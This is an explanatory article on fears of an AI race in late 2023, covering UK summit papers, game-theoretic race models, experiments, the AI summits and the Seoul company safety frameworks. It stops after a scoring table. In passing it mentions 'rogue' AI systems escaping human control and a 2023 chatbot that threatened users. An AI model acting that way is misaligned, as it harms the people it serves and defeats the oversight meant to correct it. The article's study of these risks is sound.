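# AI race fears of late 2023 and what followed: from the Bletchley summit to competition-first policy

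## What was feared about an AI race in late 2023

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to build the most capable AI systems first. In late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT made such systems familiar to the public, many researchers feared that this competition would lead developers to test less and release sooner because their rivals did. They also feared that governments would hesitate to restrain their own companies in case another country took the lead. British officials described versions of these fears in the papers they published for the first global AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

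Between late 2023 and December 2026, governments met at further summits, the United States changed its AI policy, and several developers rewrote their safety rules. Readers can therefore compare what people feared with what companies and states did, provided the fears are stated specifically enough to be proved wrong.

### The companies and the summit

The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI* (October 2023), defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, built such models in late 2023. OpenAI had GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT. Google had an AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded to give more weight to safety, offered a chatbot named Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook,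 released its Llama models openly, so anyone could download and adapt them. The government's companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), said that Amazon and Apple might join this group within 18 months.

The UK government estimated that developing a leading model cost tens of millions of pounds and expected the cost to rise to hundreds of millions or even billions. OpenAI's chief executive had already put the cost of GPT-4 above $100 million. Much of the money came from larger technology companies, Microsoft in OpenAI's case and Amazon in Anthropic's. A reputation for having the best model was valuable because it attracted investment, as officials observed in Annex A, and users, whose data helped to improve the next model. The leader might also extend its lead by using its own AI to speed up its research.

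Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, explained his reasons for the summit a week before it opened. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were those developing it, and that they had incentives to build the best models quickest, so they should not be left to judge their own work. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute inside government to test models, he said, but would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody yet fully understood. He had invited China because he thought a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. He wanted the summit to produce an international statement on the risks, which became the Bletchley Declaration, and an expert panel modelled on the one for climate change, a proposal whose later results include the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

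Britain was also a competitor. In his June *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told an industry audience that the country must act quickly to keep its place among the world's technology capitals. In October he promised that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

### The discussion paper on the race to the bottom

The best-known version of the fear appears in one paragraph of the discussion paper, under a heading about insufficient incentives. Officials started with a common market failure, in which a company that emits carbon has too little reason to cut its emissions because it bears only part of the damage. Similarly, an AI developer earns the revenue from a model while society bears many of the harms. The UK government added that developers were competing to get products to market quickly, and that this could lead to a race to the bottom, in which each developer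 spends less on safety because it fears falling behind.

The two steps have different consequences. Even a monopolist would under-invest in safety if others bore the damage. In a race, we should also expect safety spending to fall or rules to loosen when a rival gets close.

Officials also said that a developer trying to behave better than the rest could find it hard to commit alone to strict safety standards, because doing so might put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but anyone who shows it alone loses. The UK government used the same term for relations among countries, and added that the danger would grow if developers could maintain or increase the recent pace of progress.

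Officials cited press reports about Microsoft and Google as evidence of intense competition. For the claim that competitors skimp on safety, they cited mainly theoretical work, including formal models of races. They wrote "could" rather than "will", and they presented the document as a basis for discussion, not as policy. One footnote quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The details were to be worked out case by case. The promise therefore required nothing of OpenAI until a rival came that close, and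 the fact that it remained in place until then would be little evidence of whether such promises hold.

The same officials also worried about too little competition. If a few firms dominated, there could be less innovation, less choice for consumers and more scope for manipulating them. This was an objection to slowing the race by reducing the number of competitors.

### Five scenarios for 2030

Annex A used scenarios to explore the future. The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far states cooperate. The office's fuller *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) describes the method. Taking two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that seemed implausible, which left 13, and experts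 voted for the five they found most varied and interesting. The office then scored each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | Capability | Openness of access | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

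In "Unpredictable advanced AI", the surprising advances come from open-source developers outside the big companies. They link smaller systems into autonomous agents that need less computing power, while the large laboratories keep adding more. Some of these developers left those laboratories because they were worried about concentrated power. Bad actors get the same tools. Cyber incidents and conflicts between blocs of countries make it difficult to cooperate on AI.

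The scenario "AI disrupts the workforce" is closest to the usual picture of an AI race. Technology giants compete fiercely to adapt their models to particular industries, and states hurry to develop AI before their adversaries do, sharing little. Yet it has the highest safety score of the five scenarios. The systems mostly do what their operators expect, and the harm comes from unemployment, poverty and biased decisions that firms neglect to check for.

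The "Wild West" scenario has the most crowded market, with start-ups, open-source developers and large laboratories in many countries. Authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models. Governments are busy dealing with fraud and espionage, and the blocs' approaches are too different for them to agree on a long-term solution.

In the "knife edge" scenario, leading companies and governments collaborate through the 2020s and make some progress on safety measures. Then one company launches a system that seems to be artificial general intelligence, with other laboratories close behind. Cooperation is strained as countries and companies begin a new "dash for AI".

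The willingness to cooperate grows only in the "AI disappoints" scenario. Progress stalls, investors move to fusion and quantum computing, smaller developers catch up, and safety researchers use the extra time to make breakthroughs. Some harms from AI become serious enough for states to act on, though worsening climate change also pushes them to cooperate.

Five scenarios that experts picked for variety cannot establish a general rule about capability and cooperation, even though cooperation in the table is highest where capability is lowest. The UK government stated that the scenarios were not predictions. Officials deliberately left out new government interventions so that policymakers could test their own ideas against each scenario. They also excluded any largely benign future, so the pessimism is partly a result of the design. The scenarios do show which combinations of conditions informed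 people found plausible in 2023, and those people did not assume that fierce competition always goes with technically unsafe systems.

The Government Office for Science revised its scenarios in June 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes "Take-Off", in which an arms race between the United States and China pushes safety aside, and "Augmented Growth", in which allies agree on shared safety standards.

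### The race as a cause of catastrophe

Some researchers gave competition a much larger role than British officials did. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the dangers into four categories: malicious use, accidents inside organisations, "rogue" AI systems that escape human control, and the AI race. They used "AI race" to mean pressures that drive people to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions to AI, even though the outcome is in nobody's interest. They thought a failure to coordinate and stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover.

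They argued that competition selects against careful companies. A firm with rigorous safety procedures is slower, so it risks losing ground to less scrupulous rivals. Firms that would like to take more care must speed up to survive, and their leaders' good intentions make little difference. As evidence, they cited Microsoft's launch of its AI search engine in February 2023. The company's chief executive announced that a race was starting that day, and within weeks its chatbot had threatened users. They also pointed to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise capital against richer rivals. Employees who cared about safety left to form Anthropic, which in turn decided that it had to sell products.

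Hendrycks and colleagues also drew examples from older industries. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, designed the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an aircraft to match Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. These examples were chosen to illustrate how competition can undermine safety, and they don't show how often it does. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave examples of disasters that they did not attribute to competition. The *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely faded, and Chernobyl was a state project without international competitors. Their inclusion of a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory is less convincing, given the Cold War. Organisations can neglect safety without competitive pressure, so an AI company's lapse is not by itself evidence of a race.

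Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated the race between states with a hypothetical calculation. Military leaders believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, which could end in human extinction, and that holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If they weigh only these two risks, they will choose more autonomy whenever they consider defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction, because 0.99 times the harm of defeat then exceeds 0.10 times the harm of extinction. People who see a war as a struggle for existence easily judge defeat to be that bad. The other side reasons in the same way, so both end up in greater danger and neither gains much advantage.

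This example depends almost entirely on the 99. If restraint raised the chance of defeat by only five percentage points, the leaders would have to consider defeat twice as bad as extinction for the gamble to make sense. Much of the disagreement about a race between states is about how decisive each government believes a lead in AI to be, and whether that belief is correct.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) described companies as already racing to match or exceed human abilities in most cognitive work. Its 24 authors included pioneers of modern neural networks and four scholars at Chinese institutions. They warned that because advanced AI lacked the effective regulation that medicines, finance and nuclear energy had, companies and countries might seek an edge by cutting corners, much as manufacturers once saved money by releasing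 waste into rivers. They saw a similar pressure on companies, governments and armed forces that used AI, which might have to give up expensive human checks on its decisions or lose out to those who did.

Bengio and colleagues asked technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to pause their development if necessary. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if a model showed a specified dangerous ability. Unless all the leading companies adopt equally strict versions, an if-then commitment is a promise that one developer makes alone, which British officials thought hard to sustain. Bengio and colleagues offered these commitments only as a temporary measure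 until regulation arrived, and asked for independent scrutiny of them. They did not say how long the commitments could hold if regulation failed to come.

### Doubters, and the hope of a race to the top

Doubts about these fears were mostly about the technology's progress. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko warned that extrapolation is a very inexact process. The experts whom British officials consulted for Annex A predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2070, or never. If AI were to stall, a race to build it would waste money and endanger few people. That objection is much weaker now. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was reporting that AI systems worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in certain domains.

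Doubt about the motives of those predicting general AI has lasted better. The UK government noted that many of the experts who said general AI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and companies had clear reasons to keep up excitement about their chosen technology. Talk of a race can also help sell that technology, so a developer's own account of the pressure on it needs to be checked against what it did.

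Other critics objected to the summit's priorities. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, reported complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" focus on hypothetical risks, and Computer Weekly published the criticism that speculative dangers were drawing attention away from harms already under way. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought Sunak was inconsistent because he had said that companies should not mark their own homework, yet seemed content to let them continue. These criticisms are all consistent with the idea that competition erodes safety, and the expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took that idea for granted and found the remedy too weak.

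A more direct challenge came from people who hoped competition could improve safety through a "race to the top", in which competitors copy and improve on each other's safety practices. Anthropic expressed this hope when it published a safety policy in September 2023. Sunak made a national version of the argument when he said that safe AI would bring Britain jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues did not use the phrase, but they wanted regulation to give companies with higher safety standards a competitive advantage, which would produce the same effect.

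The hope depends on someone rewarding the careful company, whether a customer who can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, an employee who prefers to work there, or a regulator who keeps the careless rival out. Without that reward, care is only a burden to the company. Companies can also copy a competitor's new exemption as readily as its new safeguard.

### Six assumptions and how to score them

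The late-2023 writings can be reduced to six claims that events could support or contradict. A case supports a claim only if the predicted outcome occurred and race pressure helped cause it. Good evidence of that cause is a safety rule whose text depends on what rivals do, or a document in which decision-makers name a competitor as their reason. A change of course soon after a rival's advance is weaker evidence, especially if something else would have been enough to cause the change, such as an election, a need for revenue, poor management or an honest change of mind about the risk. If such a cause explains the outcome, the case leaves the claim unproven. A case counts against a claim if the pressure was strong and the predicted outcome did not follow. If the evidence is divided, the verdict is mixed.

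1. *Competition makes developers under-invest in safety.* The UK government raised this as a possibility, and Hendrycks and colleagues held it with more confidence. Shorter testing, smaller safety teams or looser rules after a rival's advance would support it. Steady or growing effort while rivals close in would count against it. The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues proposed would make a simple yardstick if developers published comparable budgets.

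2. *Safety promises made alone do not hold.* This goes a step beyond its source, since the UK government wrote that such commitments could be hard to make, and the assumption is that developers will also fail to keep them. It gains support if a developer drops a promise, or makes it conditional on rivals, once the promise begins to cost something. A developer that keeps its word at visible expense while others do not follow would be strong evidence against it. Promises that have never cost anything do not test it at all.

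3. *Faster progress worsens the pressure.* The source is again the discussion paper. Here the evidence has to be a comparison over time, with safeguards slipping more when models improve quickly than when they improve slowly. If rapid progress instead made developers delay releases or brought governments to the table, the assumption would be in trouble.

4. *States race too, so cooperation stays thin.* The workforce scenario in Annex A describes such a world, and the wartime calculation of Hendrycks and colleagues offers a reason for it. Governments would bear it out by refusing or abandoning joint limits because of a rival. Limits that the United States and China both accepted, and that each could verify, would be the clearest refutation. A general declaration shows little either way, because signing one requires no government to give anything up.

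5. *The frontier stays with a few firms and open models do not catch up, unless much cheaper methods appear.* The UK government reported the first part as the balance of opinion among the experts it consulted, with costs as the main reason, and added the exception itself. The exception makes the claim hard to refute, so its halves need separate scores: whether the gap closed, and whether cheaper methods closed it. In January 2024 the Government Office for Science made a bolder claim, that the leading companies would quickly catch up with any notable open-source advance. Open models that drew level and stayed level would contradict it.

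6. *Visible danger brings coordination.* This has the thinnest support in the sources. It rests mainly on "AI disappoints", where harms from AI help to bring states together but climate change does part of the work. Joint rules among competitors after a serious incident, or after a model shows an alarming new ability, would count in its favour; an incident that led only to separate national measures, or to faster racing, would count against it. Bengio and colleagues were unwilling to rely on it. Climate change had taken decades to acknowledge and confront, they wrote, and for AI decades could be too long. The assumption also pulls against the third, because a sudden jump in what AI can do is both a reason to hurry and a visible danger, and the same event may push some developers and governments towards speed and others towards restraint.

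## How a race can make cutting corners rational

The fears of late 2023 are based on a trade-off between safety and speed, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. A disaster would hurt developers too, so the trade-off alone does not show that they will take large risks. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when the pressure to win outweighs the wish to avoid disaster.

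*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presents an early model that several later ones extend. In the model, teams race to build the first true AI. It assumes that this AI would be extremely powerful and that a careless team could cause a disaster with it.

### The model

Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so each added unit of safety slows it by one unit. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows, so a winner with safety 0.7 runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

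Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. High enmity need not involve hatred. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that states may also have it because the technology would make the winner much stronger.

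Suppose two teams know their own and each other's capabilities, and the follower is a distance D behind. The leader has chosen safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s × (1 − e). To overtake, the follower must make up the distance D by taking fewer precautions, so its safety has to be just under s − D. Its expected payoff would then be roughly s − D, since it would win.

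Overtaking pays when s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The follower therefore overtakes a leader that is more careful than D/e, while a leader that is less careful runs extra risk for no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader settles at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is more than 1. The follower settles at (1 − e) × D/e, as Emery-Xu and colleagues show. The two scores are then equal, and the leader would lose if it took more care.

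With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by accepting defeat and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so the follower would overtake. At 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 either way.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
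| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The leader wins in every row, so the follower's presence changes only how much risk the leader takes. Without a rival, the leader would choose full safety. Both teams would be better off if the leader took full precautions and the follower agreed not to exploit them. In the first row, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. This is the collective action problem that British officials described.

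### More teams and more information

When all capabilities are public, how careful the leader is depends only on its lead over the second team. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams still increases the danger on average, because when capabilities are drawn at random, a larger field is more likely to contain a close second. Adding teams also increases the danger when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race more dangerous when differences in capability are small. They can make it safer when differences are large, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

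Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing, 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if everything is public. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, however, the risk is lower when everything is public (67 per cent) than when each team knows only its own capability (78 per cent).

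### Luck and the desperate follower

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a small advantage in performance improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. They called a race "decisive" when small advantages matter a great deal. In an extremely decisive race, their model reproduces the leader's level of D/e. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, so states become more careful. Openness also looks better in their model, because public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive.

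Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The project later went ahead with its first test although some physicists still worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. The example fits, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, so enmity had risen along with confidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that states which expect rapid progress probably also regard the race as decisive. If so, this would explain how faster progress could worsen the pressure, which is the third assumption.

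*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and can wait until they understand a technology better. A follower gives up if it has little chance of winning or does not greatly mind losing. A capable and very hostile follower gambles on a risky version while it is still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. For that kind of rival, a narrower gap makes the race safer, the opposite of what D/e implies in the original model.

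### How dangerous the race has to be

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. Careless developers move faster but may lose everything in a setback. If they move 1.5 times as fast in a short race for a large prize, developers do better if all are careless than if all are safe, as long as the probability of a setback is below about 33 per cent, because the prize arrives 1.5 times as quickly. Above that level everyone would do better by being safe, but carelessness still spreads at any probability below about 78 per cent, because a careless developer who avoids a setback takes the whole prize from a careful one. Regulation helps between these two figures. Han and colleagues found that safety rules can leave developers worse off below 33 per cent, and that developers are careful anyway above 78 per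 cent. In long races, where the income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe and reciprocating strategies do much better.

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow firms to respond to each other as the race goes on. One of them, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too, which is close to how some company chiefs have described their own position. Even then, both firms can keep going until disaster strikes if news of a rival's decision travels too slowly, and they always keep going if each thinks the other would probably never stop.

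*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium. This gives some theoretical support to the sixth assumption, that visible danger brings coordination, though firms in the model know the risk exactly and real firms do not. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can react.

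The two Fudenberg and Koh papers reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information is dangerous, because they consider a different kind of information. In the 2013 Armstrong model, teams choose only once, and learning how strong a rival is can only affect how many corners they cut. Firms that meet repeatedly can use information about each other's conduct to reward restraint. Requiring developers to disclose their capabilities could therefore intensify a race if they had no way of responding to one another's restraint.

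### Promises and the number of firms

Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse a binding promise by one team, but their payoffs imply that a partial promise can be worse than none, at least when there are only two teams and one must win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, as before, if the leader publicly commits to full safety, the follower overtakes with safety just under 0.8. The risk of disaster falls from 60 to about 20 per cent, and the leader's payoff stays at 0.4 even though it loses. If the leader promises safety of only 0.5, however, the follower wins with safety just under 0.3, and the risk rises to about 70 per cent.

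*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. But she and her colleagues also found that a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too.

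Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about acting alone. In his main example, three competing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A limit on research that applies to all three stretches this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1 per cent. When only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a forecasting group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that pace. The figures illustrate a mechanism but do not measure how strong it is in reality.

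### When safety is cheap, or pays

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by k units instead, the leader's safety would be D/(k × e), where D is the lead and e is the enmity, so halving k has the same effect as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8. How much safety slows real developers is harder to establish, and it matters in the later American argument over what safety rules would cost.

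Technical progress does not always make a race safer. Stafford and colleagues found that making a risky version of a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy it when they would otherwise have chosen a less powerful version. This offsets some of the safety benefit and occasionally raises the total risk. The effect, which they call risk compensation, is strongest where enmity is low. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power can also raise or lower risk, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it.

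Some models drop the assumption that safety is only an expense for the developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear part of the cost when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. More competition among these companies generally leads the developer to invest more in safety, which is a version of the race to the top. We can infer little from this result about competition among developers. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider competing developers and find that they may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, or too late because each waits to learn from the other's mistakes.

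### Experiments with human players

Direct tests are rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played as companies in two-player races. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each. Whoever was ahead when it ended won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

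Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The results that support race theory come from analyses added afterwards. The most robust finding was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when behind and less when ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

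In the 2013 model, too, the follower is less careful than the leader. The model also implies that both become more careful as the gap widens, but the experiment gave no evidence of this. Every player had a rival, so there is no comparison with people developing alone. Unsafe play also paid better in each round even when both players chose it, which makes it hard to separate the fear of losing from the desire for more money. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the disaster in the 2013 model hurts everyone.

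Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and technology companies, offers looser evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Players running companies generally ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Cooperation usually required a government to step in. These findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, and the game was meant partly to raise awareness of AI risks. They show that people readily behave this way in the game, but provide little evidence of how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

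### Predictions for the cases

In the race model, a leader reduces its precautions as a rival gets closer, roughly in proportion to the lead it loses, but only if the lead was already smaller than the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead that shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6 changes nothing, because the leader can maintain full safety in both cases. The obvious test is the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI system that shook confidence in the American lead in January 2025. A developer that kept its safeguards after that release may still have had a large enough lead to do so, and its behavior is evidence against the race model only if its lead was already smaller than the enmity. Stafford and colleagues would expect the leader to increase its precautions as the rival caught up if the rival had been both capable and desperate while it was behind.

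A more hostile rival should also lower the leader's safety. In the two-team calculation, only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. Governments can affect both the leader's advantage (D) and the follower's enmity (e) at once. Export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips abroad, may widen the leader's advantage while convincing the follower that losing would be intolerable. If D and e both double, their ratio stays the same and the leader is no safer than before.

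Making safeguards less time-consuming should weaken the incentive to cut corners. Facing the same rival, a developer under pressure would probably keep the safeguards that take little time and drop those that delay a release.

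## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Paris and New Delhi

In several of these models, competitors do better when they can agree on limits and check that the others respect them. Governments had a chance to negotiate such limits at four AI summits: Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The first two concentrated on the dangers of frontier AI. In Paris, most leaders preferred to talk about investment and growth, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

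### Bletchley Park

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration on the first day at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They thought companies that build unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to test them, and encouraged those companies to explain publicly how they measured and reduced dangerous abilities.

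The declaration required nothing specific of any government. Its signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own policies, which could differ by country. They also agreed that regulation should be proportionate and favour innovation. They did not mention competition between companies or countries, although British officials had warned of a race to the bottom in a discussion paper a week earlier. Their closest remark was that investment was accelerating.

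On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies discussed testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group did not include China. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak called the governments "like-minded". The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after release. They also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where it was safe, and work towards common standards.

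In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), British officials wrote that participants had agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The agreement itself was looser, with governments acting within their own legal frameworks and companies supporting "appropriate" independent evaluation. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when. The companies also did not promise to hold back a model that did badly.

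Participants also raised ideas that would have bound competitors much more tightly. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need the force of law. One suggestion was that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before deploying it, by passing it through a series of "gates". Another was that governments should test models early in their training. Rules that bind every developer are the usual remedy for a collective action problem. Participants left these ideas for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

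The Bletchley summit had two lasting results. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there and the United States announced its own, and by early 2025 the United States was chairing a network of such institutes. The countries at the summit also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, and each promised to nominate experts for it. This became the International AI Safety Report.

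### What companies promised in Seoul

At Seoul, governments added little to what they had agreed at Bletchley. Ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Governments also aimed to develop proposals on severe risks in time for the French summit, British officials announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

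Companies made the more demanding promises. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the French summit. In it, the company would do four things:

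- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- explain which safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds
- commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could do so

The last promise is a pause commitment, and the companies did not make it conditional on their competitors' actions. They also made it jointly, which seems to address British officials' earlier worry about a developer binding itself while its rivals stay free.

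But each company could choose its own thresholds, and the pledge included no means of enforcement. The companies said their approaches might change as the science developed, and promised only to explain the changes publicly. The commitments also covered only frontier models, so a company that was some way behind could argue that it did not yet need a framework.

### Who kept the promises

The most basic check is whether a company published anything. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, kept a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version from around the time of the Paris summit shows frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, including a draft from xAI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute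 in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. Four more companies had joined since Seoul, but only one of them, the start-up Magic, had a framework. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the total had risen to twelve.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied the stricter test of whether companies had met every component of the Seoul promise, and found that most had not. It named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that fell short, although Meta and xAI were both on METR's list of companies with frameworks.

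The most detailed scoring came at the end of the year, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a score, the supporting quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve.

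| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

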